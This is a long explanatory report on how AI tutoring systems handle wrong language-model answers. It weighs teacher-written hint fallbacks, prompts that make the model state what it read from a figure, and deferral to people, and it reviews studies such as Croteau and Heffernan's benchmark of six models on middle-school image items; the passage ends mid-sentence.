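# Human fallback and guardrails for unreliable answers in AI tutoring systems

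## How AI tutors use a model's answers, and how often the answers are wrong

An AI tutoring system is software that sets a student problems, responds to the student's work and chooses what to set next. For decades before language models, these systems ran on answer keys, hints and rules that people wrote in advance. Many newer ones use a large language model for part of this work. A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text and, in most current versions, to images. The tutoring system may show the model's answer to the student unchanged, present it as a hint, or convert it into a score used to decide what to teach next.

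Some of those answers are wrong, and there are four main positions on what a system should do when it cannot rely on them. The first is that it should show teacher-written help instead. The second is that it should keep using the model but have it output what it extracted from a figure or source, and where that appears, so that someone can check it. The third is that it should pass doubtful cases to a person. The fourth is that it should show the model's answers unchecked, because the best models are now right so often that the checks may harm students more than the errors do.

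### One student's answer, from item to next item

In a hypothetical item (the field's word for a single problem or question), a graph shows a tank filling with water. The vertical axis has a gridline every two liters, and the curve crosses the third gridline at three minutes. The only text is a question about how much water the tank holds at three minutes. A student types 6, which is correct.

A conventional tutor doesn't need a language model for any of this. It compares the student's 6 with a stored key and records a correct answer. If the student types 3, it shows a hint that a teacher wrote for this item, such as a reminder to check what one gridline stands for. Either way, the score goes to the learner model, the system's running estimate of what the student knows. This model usually has a separate entry for each skill, such as reading a scale or finding a slope. Correct answers raise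 the estimate for a skill, and wrong ones lower it. The system then uses the estimate to choose the next item. In mastery learning, a common scheme, it keeps setting practice on a skill until the estimate passes a threshold.

A tutoring system can use a language model at almost every step. The model can solve the problem, which matters when a student photographs homework that has no stored answer key, or when the key gives only a final number and the tutor has to explain the steps. It can write hints. It can also assess the student's work, especially sentences or lines of algebra that can't be scored by a simple comparison. If the system records that assessment, it enters the learner model and affects lessons after the conversation ends. Ordinary software can still choose the next problem, but it relies on the estimate of the student's knowledge produced by the earlier steps.

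Suppose the model misreads each gridline as one liter and gets 3. It tells the student who correctly typed 6 to look at the graph again. The system then records an error the student did not make, lowers its estimate of the student's skill at reading scales and sets an easier graph. It praises a classmate who typed 3, raises that student's estimate and sets a harder problem, and neither record looks unusual.

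### Solving, helping and judging

In that example, the model failed to solve the item, which led to bad help and bad scores. But a model can solve an item and still do poorly at helping students and scoring their work.

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer that is bad tutoring. A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A good tutor would have the student substitute 2 into the equation. A bad one replies that x is 5 and supplies the whole derivation, which is correct but leaves the student nothing to do. Hazra and colleagues tested eleven models, ten of them with freely downloadable weights, and found that the rate of what they class as pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer dialogues. They wrote the student's messages in those dialogues to push the tutor step by step toward failure, so 77.8% does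 not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, but it does show that a correct solution is no guarantee of good tutoring.

A study from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026), found that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-on-one human tuition. Tes, in *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), reported that one tool in particular struggled to give high-quality feedback.

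To judge a student's work, a model has to follow someone else's reasoning, including reasoning that goes wrong halfway. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) found that models that solved nearly all of a set of university physics problems still had trouble giving partial credit for flawed work.

A tutor can also grade an answer correctly when its model can't solve the problem. Items from a published curriculum come with answers, so a tutor built on one can often score a final number without asking the model to solve anything. This keeps a student who correctly typed 6 from being marked wrong. The supplied answer helps less with hints, because a model given the answer 6 may still misread the axis and explain the answer badly. Poor solving accuracy is therefore a warning about grading and hints, but solving accuracy is a poor measure of how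 well a model does either.

### What Croteau and Heffernan measured

In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan (2026) measured how well models solve problems like the tank example. Both work at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, and Heffernan co-founded ASSISTments, a platform that provides hints, scoring and experiments on teaching in ordinary classrooms.

They started with 541 items from Illustrative Mathematics, a middle-school curriculum. Each item had one picture and one final answer that a computer could score. They then selected the 376 image-required items, those whose figure holds at least one quantity, label or relation that the solution needs and the text lacks. One rater labeled the items. A second rater, working blind on a sample of 153, agreed with the first 88% of the time on whether an item needed its figure.

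Six models from OpenAI and xAI attempted every item in three independent runs. Croteau and Heffernan counted an item as solved if the model got it right in at least two of the three, a measure they call majority-correct accuracy. The table shows this accuracy for runs that included the item's figure, alongside percentages based on single runs. The last column divides correct runs by all runs in which the model gave an answer.

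| Model (version date) | Items solved | Runs wrong | Runs refused | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 57.7% | 32% | 11% | 65% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 52.4% | 27% | 19% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 42.6% | 42% | 16% | 51% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 40.2% | 28% | 32% | 59% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 35.4% | 49% | 13% | 43% |
| Grok 2 (December 2024) | 34.0% | 59% | 7% | 37% |

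The headline range, 34.0% to 57.7%, counts a refusal (an explicit statement that the model cannot answer) as a failure. A tutoring system can respond to a refusal by doing something else, but a wrong answer looks like any other answer. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 solved about the same share of items, yet GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer in 42% of runs and Grok 4 in 28%. A tutor that displayed every answer except refusals would have done best with o3, but about one in three of the answers displayed would still have been wrong.

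Choosing a "reasoning" model, one trained to work through intermediate steps before it replies, was not a dependable fix for wrong answers. The three reasoning models in the study (o4-mini, o3 and Grok 4) solved an average of 12.8 percentage points more of the items than the other three. Croteau and Heffernan's test found no reliable difference (p = 0.197), but it could hardly have found one, because there are only twenty ways to split six models into two named groups of three, and a two-sided test of this sort therefore cannot get much below p = 0.1.

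It is harder to say how far these results apply to other schoolwork. Croteau and Heffernan chose items that cannot be solved from the text alone, so the results do not show how well models do on middle-school mathematics as a whole. All the items come from one curriculum, and no students or teachers took the same test. The materials are public, so models may have seen some of them in training, which would raise their scores. Strict scoring has the opposite effect. It allows no numerical tolerance, so a model that reads 5.9 from a graph is marked wrong when the answer key has 6. In part of the study, models were given the same items without their figures, and a hand audit of 83 items traced many failures to misread figures.

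Their advice sorts items rather than models. Where most models succeed (their example is an item that at least five of the six solve), they see a stronger candidate for automated feedback and for updates to the learner model. A low-agreement item is one that few of the tested models solve reliably, or on which their answers differ. There they want the system to apply a guardrail, meaning a rule or step that limits what the model's answer may do before it reaches a student or a record. They name three:

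- a fallback to human-written hints, which the system shows unchanged in place of the model's answer
- prompts that require visual-evidence binding, which means stating what one reads from the figure, and where, before any algebra
- deferral, which passes the case to a person

Whichever fallback the system uses, it should not use the model's output to grade the student or update the learner model. In the tank example, the system might show the student a teacher's hint about the scale, ask for "one gridline is two liters, and the curve crosses the third" before any answer, or send the item to a teacher. In each case, the system would not count the student's 6 as an error based on the model's output alone.

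Croteau and Heffernan proposed these three guardrails but did not test them, so their study is good evidence that the six models were unreliable on these items but does not show whether the guardrails help students. The researchers say they did not explore scaffolding prompts or collaboration between people and models, and they list pilots in real tutoring systems as future work. They also give no cut-off for low agreement, so a designer would have to decide what to do with an item that three of the six models solve.

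### Later models

Models have improved a lot since then, though unevenly. The most encouraging results on diagrams come from the physics study by Donaldson and colleagues at University College London. They wrote fifteen problems that required the accompanying diagram, five each in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics, and collected three solutions per problem from each model in November and December 2025. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96.3% in quantum mechanics, where the diagrams showed particle interactions. ChatGPT-5.1 scored between 93.7% and 95.8% across the three subjects.

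In one mechanics problem, the diagram showed a horizontal force acting on an object on a slope. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took the force to be parallel to the slope, as it more often is in textbooks, so everything they derived afterward was wrong. The two newer models mostly read the arrow correctly. Donaldson and colleagues still advise checking how a model has read a diagram, because a model that fails to read one tends to assume the textbook arrangement.

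These scores are not directly comparable with Croteau and Heffernan's, so the difference does not measure progress. ChatGPT-4o, which both studies tested, earned 81% to 87% of the marks on the physics diagrams and solved 35.4% of the middle-school items. Some of that difference may come from updates, since the physics team used the web version more than a year after the release of the version that Croteau and Heffernan tested. Much of it probably comes from the scoring, because the physics team gave marks for each sound step, while the middle-school study gave credit only for a matching final answer. Fifteen problems is also a small set.

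Puzzles for younger children were harder for the models. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 701 multiple-choice questions from primary-school examinations in Zambia and India. The questions consisted almost entirely of pictures, and guessing would score 25%. As of January 2026, the models scored between 23% and 78%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 76%.

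Huti and colleagues set the minimum for classroom usefulness at 94%, the share of questions on which three adult markers all gave the same answer. This threshold is rough and, if anything, low. On the other 6% of questions, two markers agreed and one did not, so the average marker matched the majority answer about 98% of the time.

Huti and colleagues estimated how much each visual skill changed accuracy, holding the model, the source of the question and its format constant. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher on questions about changes of size than on questions without that skill, and 1.4 points higher on counting questions. It was 5 points lower on questions involving rotation, 5.8 points lower for reflection and 9 points lower for folding. These are averages over all 45 models, many of which scored close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose, so the drop may be larger for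 a strong model. Mean accuracy also fell from 38% on clean images to about 30% on images with clear visual noise, such as bad photocopying, and the best models had the steepest drops. The questions come from demanding aptitude tests rather than everyday lessons, but Huti and colleagues warn that a model that misjudges such pictures can mark work incorrectly and give help that misleads a child.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported a wider gap in the same month. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and adults scored 94.1% on 388 basic visual tasks, such as following a line through crossings or spotting a difference.

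The January results are old by this field's standards. By November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Neon had scored 94.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol 93.6%, both at high effort, on the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* from Roboflow, a computer-vision company. Despite its name, the test is unrelated to the school puzzles. Its questions are not school items, so these scores cannot replace the missing ones on the 376 middle-school items or the 701 puzzles. But they make it very likely that a current model would beat 57.7% on Croteau and Heffernan's set, perhaps by a wide margin. Until someone reruns the tests, we can only guess how many errors would remain and whether they would still be concentrated in folding and rotation, as they were in January.

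### Errors in chatbots that teachers have set up

All of these figures come from tests in which the model worked alone. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when people used such systems. It draws on 900 conversations from Playlab, a platform where teachers build chatbots by writing instructions in plain language. The conversations, collected between February 2025 and July 2026, were between 35 deployed chatbots and their intended users, who were all adults in higher education and mostly students.

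Liu and colleagues sorted the failures under 29 codes, two of which match the two students in the tank example. A "missed error" is a student's mistake that the chatbot overlooks or affirms, as when a student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot congratulates them. A "false error" is a correct answer that the chatbot marks wrong, such as a valid proof that differs from the model answer. Missed errors and false errors each occurred in at most 10% of conversations. A broader code, incorrect content, covers false statements, miscalculations and misgraded answers, and applied to 10.1% of conversations. The most common failure was unrelated to correctness. In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required.

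The chatbots misjudged student work in a tenth of conversations, but the share of student answers they misjudged could be well above that, because many conversations included no student work to judge. The study does not report this share. Only 8 of the 35 deployed chatbots had helping students learn as their main function, and four of the ten busiest answered questions about syllabuses and course logistics. The figures also provide little evidence about diagrams, since only 7 of the 35 chatbots accepted images.

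A language model assigned most of the labels. Two of the researchers labeled 45 conversations by hand, and the model's labels matched the labels they agreed on with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). That is a good score across all 29 codes, but it is weak evidence that the model is accurate on any single code. At a rate of 10%, for example, only four or five of the 45 conversations would likely contain incorrect content.

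Liu and colleagues also tested their own guardrail, in one of the few studies here to try a remedy on people. They added instructions to the teacher's, including ones to ground claims in the available evidence and to check calculations and feedback. They then randomly assigned 200 college students, each playing the intended user, to chatbots with or without the added instructions. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations without them and 2.1% with them. Conversations in which the chatbot gave away the full solution before the student had tried the problem rose from 6.0% to 9.8%, but with 100 students in each group, that rise could easily be chance.

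## The case for hints written by people

Even with the instructions that Liu and colleagues added, the model still wrote every reply. In an older remedy, a person writes and checks the hints in advance, and the system shows the same text to every student who needs it. A teacher who finds a mistake in a hint can correct it once for everybody. A model can make a new mistake in every reply because it writes a new one each time. Supporters of human-written hints conclude that a tutor shouldn't let a model write its own help on items it handles poorly.

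In No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, Daisy Christodoulou puts the error rate of textbooks and older tutoring software at or near zero, especially from the second edition on. For a language model, she uses an error rate of 0.14% of messages. That figure comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British classroom trial of Google's LearnLM model in which students who received a fixed hint did worst. At 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks a year, a student would see about 12 errors a year if nobody caught them. Christodoulou thinks that is enough to make students doubt the chatbot even when it is right.

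She gives no count of errors in textbooks, so the near-zero figure is an assumption, though a reasonable one. She is not against model tutors, and the British trial impressed her. But her own organization, which assesses students' writing, could not get models to write reliable questions about the specific errors in a student's text, so it assigns ready-made multiple-choice questions based on the student's overall score.

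### Three ways to use what people write

Suppose the item is "Solve 2(x + 4) = 18." The answer is 5. A common wrong answer is 7, which a student gets by multiplying the x by 2 but not the 4, which gives 2x + 4 = 18. A current model would rarely get this wrong, but the steps below are the same for an item that it often fails.

The simplest arrangement is to replace the model's answer with a hint written by a teacher. The teacher writes a general hint for the item and perhaps a separate one for each mistake she expects. The system uses a rule, such as the one Croteau and Heffernan suggest, to flag the item as one where it will not use the model. When a student types 7, the system shows the hint stored for 7: "The 2 multiplies everything in the parentheses. What is 2 times 4?"

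A teacher can also write the solution and leave the explaining to the model. She writes out the steps (divide both sides by 2 to get x + 4 = 9, then subtract 4) and notes that a student who answers 7 usually didn't multiply the 4 by 2. The system places this in the prompt, the text a model receives along with the student's message. When a student answers 7, the model already has the right answer and a likely reason for the wrong one, so it doesn't need to solve anything. The model can still give the wrong explanation. A student who types 13 has probably halved the 18 and then added 4 instead of subtracting it, and the model may give that student the advice meant for 7.

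The model can also draft the hints, which a checker reviews before any student sees them. Suppose the answer to an equation is 5. The system sends the equation to the model weeks ahead, and the model drafts a worked solution. The checker stores the draft if it ends in 5 and each line follows from the last. If it ends in 7, the checker rejects it and writes a hint by hand. An approved draft works exactly like a teacher's hint. Software can do part of the checking, because any draft that disagrees with the answer key must be wrong.

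### Do people write better hints?

In *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints*, Pardos and Bhandari (2023) ran what they believe was the first experiment on whether students learn from a language model's hints. They used two algebra lessons from OATutor, an open-source tutoring system whose hints come from undergraduates with tutoring experience. The learners were 77 adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each took a three-question test, worked through five practice problems with either human-written or ChatGPT hints, and then retook the test.

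To get the ChatGPT hints, Pardos and Bhandari gave the December 2022 version each problem and kept its worked answer. Of the 40 answers, 28 (70%) passed a manual check. The other 12 contained wrong answers and wrong steps, so the researchers dropped those problems from the experiment. The trial therefore compared human-written hints with ChatGPT hints that a person had approved. It did not measure how the rejected 30% would have affected learning.

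Scores rose by about 24 percentage points in both lessons with human-written hints, compared with 11 and 2 points with ChatGPT's hints. Only the gains from human-written hints were statistically significant.

The larger follow-up, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), found no clear advantage for human-written hints. Pardos and Bhandari used the same ChatGPT version, added college algebra and statistics, and added a group that saw only the answer, with no hints. Among 274 learners, ChatGPT's hints produced significantly larger learning gains than no hints (p = 0.011). The improvement from human-written hints over no hints narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.087), and the difference between human and ChatGPT hints could easily be due to chance (p = 0.416).

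| Trial | Hints | Learners | Score before | Score after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, elementary algebra | Human | 19 | 59.7% | 84.3% | 24.6 |
| 2023, elementary algebra | ChatGPT | 21 | 74.7% | 85.8% | 11.1 |
| 2023, intermediate algebra | Human | 17 | 50.9% | 74.6% | 23.7 |
| 2023, intermediate algebra | ChatGPT | 20 | 80.1% | 81.8% | 1.7 |
| 2024, four subjects | Human | 86 | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
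| 2024, four subjects | ChatGPT | 98 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |
| 2024, four subjects | None | 90 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |

In every comparison in the table, the group that started lower gained more. The ChatGPT group in intermediate algebra began at 80% and had little room to improve. In both 2023 lessons, the ChatGPT group finished with the higher score. In 2024, the ChatGPT group started ten points behind, partly because 28 of its 98 learners were assigned college algebra, the hardest subject, compared with 16 of the 86 given human-written hints. Within each subject, the two groups' starting scores did not differ significantly. The 2024 trial also excluded 120 of its 394 recruits, most of whom never attempted one of the tests. Neither trial is strong evidence that either people or ChatGPT write better hints.

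After the first trial, Pardos and Bhandari themselves pointed out that the human and ChatGPT help also differed in form. Human authors had broken the problems into several hints, some of them questions for the learner, while ChatGPT supplied one complete worked solution. The trials can't separate the effect of who wrote the help from the effect of its form.

Experts judging hints directly have sometimes preferred the model's. In *Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024), 44 programming teachers ranked hints for stuck beginners without knowing who or what had written them. Hints from GPT-4 with a carefully built prompt ranked above those from five experienced educators. But the models and educators had to improvise, because neither were given the task the student was attempting, whereas the author of a stored hint knows the task and has its solution. The rankings also don't measure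 whether beginners learned from the hints.

So hints written by people have not shown a clear advantage over the model's hints once someone has removed the model's errors. That weakens the case for writing every hint by hand, but not the case for checking the model's hints, since almost a third of ChatGPT's answers to ordinary algebra and statistics problems were wrong at the time of these trials.

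### Cheaper checking, and the items nobody tested

Checking hints takes far less time than writing them. Pardos and Bhandari cite estimates of 11 to 25 minutes to write the hints for one problem and enter it into a simple tutoring system, while their checkers needed about 38 seconds for each ChatGPT hint. At those rates, writing hints for the 376 picture items in *Seeing Is Solving* would take roughly 70 to 160 hours, and checking generated hints would take about four, although a hint about a graph surely takes longer to check than a few lines of algebra.

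Even the higher figure is modest for a curriculum that schools use for years. The work grows quickly if writers have to script whole conversations. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024) puts it at over 100 hours of expert time for one hour of a student's interaction. Writers also can't prepare specific hints for a homework problem they have never seen, so a student who photographs one can get only general advice from the stored hints.

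Software can take over some of the checking. Pardos and Bhandari asked ChatGPT for ten solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer, which cut the error rate from 32% across all problems to between 0% and 2% in the algebra subjects and 13% in statistics.

*Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies with similar results on ASSISTments, Heffernan's platform. Haim, Worden and Heffernan (2024) offered students explanations written by GPT-3, which did better than no support and matched explanations written by teachers. Worden and colleagues (2025) then had GPT-4 verify the explanations, which removed a significant share of the faulty ones, and students learned as much as before. Tithi and colleagues don't report how many errors remained. That number matters most to the case for hints written by people, because a stored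 error reaches every student who asks for help on the item.

The old error rates are a poor guide to how models handle text problems today. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found that by January 2024 GPT-4 solved all 180 problems in a set of simple arithmetic word problems. But both OATutor trials left out every item that needed a figure, because the ChatGPT of the time could not read images. Croteau and Heffernan want human-written hints for those items when models do badly on them, and none of these comparisons covers them. The case for the fallback there rests on the models' error rate and on the assumption that a teacher reads a graph correctly. That assumption is sound, but it doesn't establish how much a student learns from the hint.

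### Teacher-written solutions in the model's prompt

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two GPT-4 tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher taught a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, one group used only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which was GPT-4 with a brief prompt to act as a tutor and follow the student's instructions. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model with a much longer prompt. According to the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, this prompt contained the solution to each problem, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the whole solution.

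In practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same.

The two tutors differed in too many ways to establish that the teachers' solutions prevented the harm. Newvick reprints both prompts in *AI Tutor Trap*. GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's own work before it helped, reveal as little as possible at first, and never provide the full solution. It also had to tell students whether their answers were correct. Any of these rules could have protected the exam scores. To separate the effect of the solutions from that of withholding answers, Bastani and colleagues would have needed one tutor that had the solutions and gave them to students, and another that lacked them and withheld its own answers.

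The practice scores and the exam scores may well have different explanations. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, and that most of its users simply asked for the answer. Withholding answers alone would not be expected to more than double practice scores. Giving the tutor the correct solution can raise them that much more easily, because the tutor can then reliably tell a student that she is still wrong and should try again. Withholding answers looks like the better explanation for the exam scores, because a GPT Base that was always right would have given students even less reason to do the work themselves.

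People who favor human-written help can also point to this trial's textbook group, which practiced only with material written by people. Students who practiced with GPT-4, equipped with the teachers' solutions and a page of rules, did no better on the exam. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) likewise warns that the safeguards reduced a harm and should not be read as having produced a gain. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple prompts and that better ones might do more.

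Kestin and colleagues (2025) had a better result in undergraduate physics, with a tutor that also received worked solutions. In their randomized crossover trial, each student took some lessons with the AI tutor and others in class. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), the tutor outperformed active learning, in which students work on problems in class instead of listening to a lecture. The stored solutions were one of many differences between the tutor and the class, and the trial did not test the tutor without them.

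### When the stored hint misses the student's mistake

A reminder that the 2 multiplies everything in the parentheses does little for the student who typed 13, because she made a different mistake. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) objects more generally that answer keys and model solutions explain the right answer but rarely address the particular error that led a student to a wrong one. A teacher can write another hint for 13, and others after that, but students will keep making mistakes she did not foresee.

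Pal Chowdhury and colleagues measured the problem with MWPTutor, a tutor for math word problems that has a stored and a live version. They gave it only the final answer to each problem. GPT-4 proposed several solutions, broken into single calculations, and the program discarded any with faulty arithmetic or the wrong final answer. GPT-4 then wrote the help for each step, which the program checked automatically. In one problem, a boy named Cody has 49 tickets, spends 25 of them and wins 6 more. A hint for the first step could not contain the result, 24, or a word such as "subtract," and the program asked GPT-4 for new hints until one passed. The stored version did all this in advance, while the live version wrote each hint during the conversation, with access to the latest messages.

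On 45 harder problems, the stored version led the student to the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 100% for the live version and 82% for GPT-4 with ordinary tutoring instructions. But the stored version sometimes gave the answer away, and without those cases its success rate was 84%, close to that of plain GPT-4. Paid evaluators judged almost a third of its hints redundant because they asked for something the student had just said. The live version had the same fault in 12 of 88 hints. The stored version is easier to maintain, since people can rewrite the help only for the problems where it fails. The "student" in these conversations was itself a language model, and Pal Chowdhury and colleagues note that it may have tolerated poor hints that would confuse a real child.

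A mismatch between a hint and the learner's error seems to matter less to real learners than one might expect. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to turn word problems about fences into equations. After each attempt, one group saw the correct equation and another also saw a fixed explanation. For a third group, a model added two or three sentences about the learner's own error. The tailored explanations did not reliably improve test scores over the fixed one, and neither kind reliably improved them over the correct equation alone. A model also wrote the fixed explanations, so the experiment compared fixed with tailored text and did not test explanations written by people.

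Conversation did help the fourth group, who worked through each error with a model. Its prompt contained the correct equation, the fixed explanation, and instructions to ask guiding questions and withhold the answer. No person reviewed its messages. In one problem, a rectangular yard needs 500 feet of fencing, with a 10-foot gate in one of the sides of length x. A learner wrote x + 2y = 500. This could have been a slip about rectangles or a misunderstanding about the gate, so choosing a hint from that equation alone would have required a guess. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate. The learner got this right but then dropped an x again, explaining that the side with the gate needed no fence. That revealed the misunderstanding, and one more question led to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

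On test questions similar to the practice problems, this group scored 9 percentage points higher than the groups that read explanations (p = 0.048). It had no advantage on the other questions. It also practiced for 13 minutes, compared with about seven for the others, so the extra time may explain some of the benefit. Still, this is the best evidence here that a fixed hint lacks something a good live tutor can provide. The result also supports writing solutions in advance, since the successful tutor had one for every problem.

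Learners don't always prefer hints adapted to them live over hints prepared in advance. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) gave 41 people model-written hints for short science questions, some prepared in advance and some adapted to the learner's last answer. Participants valued the prepared hints for their richer context and the adapted ones for leading more directly to the answer.

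In schools, the advantage of live tutoring also depends on whether students use it. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomized trial by Oreopoulos and Low (2026) of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions where they made errors. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, while a separate study of Khan Academy practice without generative AI found a rise of about 0.10 at the same level of use. A tutoring system can show a stored hint after every wrong answer without waiting for the student to ask, but a live tutor can also step in after every error, as Asher and colleagues' did.

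## The case for making the model point to its evidence

A live tutor can ask a student about her mistake, but it will ask the wrong questions if it has misread the graph. The next remedy keeps the model but requires it to state what it has read from the figure or source before it gives an answer, a hint or a score, so that someone can check the reading first.

In *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education*, Syal, Prince and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on physics problems. The models averaged 96% on 100 plain-text problems and 74% on 44 problems that needed a figure. The two sets contained different problems, and some of the model versions differed too, so the figures may not explain the whole gap. But if a model can do the physics and misreads the picture, someone can check its reading of the picture without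 redoing the physics. That check is also much easier, because a student who can't yet work out an area can still count squares on a grid.

### The procedure

For an item with a figure, the full procedure has five steps:

1. Someone labels in advance whether the item needs its figure.
2. If it does and the figure is missing, the tutor asks for the figure and scores nothing until it arrives.
3. If the figure is there, the model lists the labels, scales and relations it reads from it, and where each one is.
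4. A person or a program checks the list.
5. The model calculates, using what is on the list.

Croteau and Heffernan recommend most of this. They don't say who should check the list, and that turns out to be the hard part.

The labels matter because a tutor shouldn't hold up a student over a picture that adds nothing. Croteau and Heffernan sorted their 541 items under four of them:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Items |
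|---|---|---|---|
| Required | The solution needs something that only the figure holds | Find the area of the shaded region | 376 |
| Useful | The text is enough, but the figure helps | Surface area of a box whose three dimensions are in the text | 122 |
| Not required | The figure adds nothing | Price of one bracelet when four cost $1 | 26 |
| Insufficient | Even with the figure, there is no single right answer | Distance between two points on a figure that doesn't settle it | 17 |

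Labeling is quick, but raters sometimes disagree. Two raters chose the same label 72% of the time on a sample that included many of the doubtful cases. When a model solved a "required" item from the text alone, Croteau and Heffernan rechecked the item, and they corrected the labels on six. In one of them, the text already said that Andre starts with $15 and saves $5 a week, and the graph showed somebody else's savings.

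A worksheet that a student photographs at home has no label. There the model has to judge for itself whether something is missing.

### When the figure is missing

Models are good at refusing to answer when a figure they need is missing, at least when the prompt makes refusing easy. Croteau and Heffernan reran the 376 items that require a figure, giving six models only the text. Each model refused in 95.4% to 98.9% of its runs. Together they answered in 198 of 6,768 runs, and 101 of those answers were correct. The correct answers came from 14 items on which a natural assumption happens to work, such as taking an unseen point to be the midpoint of a number line.

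In one item, students must find the perimeter of a wire frame that Kiran bends around an 8-by-10-inch picture. In one run without the figure, o3 added up the rectangle's sides and answered 36. The correct answer is 62.8, because the wire doesn't simply follow the rectangle. Grok 4 refused to answer, stating that it needed the figure or a description of the wire's path. A tutor can then ask the student for either one and leave her record unchanged until she responds. Accepting a description also helps students who can't see the figure. Croteau and Heffernan suggest testing whether good descriptions can replace figures, starting with the 76 items that all six models solved.

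The refusal rates probably make the models look better than they are. The prompt included an instruction to refuse if information was missing, and a form with a "not solvable" field and a list for the missing information. Models may well guess more when the prompt contains only an instruction to help the student.

A refusal is also a poor sign that the figure is missing, because the same models refused in 7% to 32% of runs that included the figure. Ordinary software can check whether it sent an image, but it can't as easily check whether it sent the right one. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) describes a student who pointed the camera at question 5 on a worksheet and got a solution to question 4.

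### When the model misreads the figure

One of Croteau and Heffernan's items asks for the area of a parallelogram drawn on a grid. The base is 3 squares and the height is 5, so the area is 15. GPT-4o got this right. In one run, o4-mini, the best model in the study, used the correct formula and multiplied correctly, but it read the height as 7 and answered 21.

Under the procedure, o4-mini would have to stop after "base 3, height 7" and wait for a check. But the prompt in this study already asked for numbered steps, and o4-mini wrote that the height spanned 7 squares before it multiplied. Writing this down didn't prevent the error, because o4-mini had already misread the picture, but it put the error on its own line, where somebody who counts the squares will find it.

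There are several candidates for that job, and each has a weakness:

- **The answer key.** Software can see that 21 is not 15 and hold the answer back. It can't do this for homework that has no key, and it won't notice a misreading that leads to the right number.
- **A stored description.** The item's author can write "base 3, height 5" once, and software can compare the model's list with it. But a tutor that has this description could simply give it to the model, which then wouldn't have to read the figure at all.
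- **Another reading.** The system can ask a second model, or ask the same one again. This fails if both count 7.
- **The student.** She has the figure in front of her, and counting the squares is good practice. But she may be the one who came for help because she can't read it.
- **A teacher.** A teacher would see the mistake in seconds, but only if she is there.

The list also has to include which part of the graph the model is using and the numbers it finds there. Another item graphs a phone battery's charge over an afternoon and asks how fast the charge falls while the battery is discharging. GPT-4o read a drop from 100% to 40% between one o'clock and four o'clock and answered 20% an hour. The battery only began to discharge at two, so the correct answer is 30% an hour. A checker who only compared the two percentages with the graph might have missed the error.

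### How often a misreading is to blame

To find out why models failed, Croteau and Heffernan audited responses to 83 of the items. They chose every item that at least one model in one group (reasoning or non-reasoning) solved at least once and that every model in the other group failed on all three runs. For each item, they compared one successful response with one failed response, with the models' names hidden.

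Only the reasoning models succeeded on 68 of the items. Of the 68 failed responses from non-reasoning models, 58 first went wrong by misreading the figure, nine were refusals, and one gave its answer in the wrong form. On the remaining 15 items, only the non-reasoning models succeeded, and the failed responses were eight refusals and seven misreadings.

The audit shows that misreading is a common cause of failure, which is enough to support the argument, but it doesn't establish that 85% of all wrong answers begin with a misreading. Croteau and Heffernan selected these items for contrast and left out the ones that no model ever solved, where other kinds of error may be more common. One researcher labeled the 68 items alone. The "misreading" category is also broad, covering everything from a wrong number on an axis to a missed pair of parallel lines, because the raters couldn't agree on finer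 categories.

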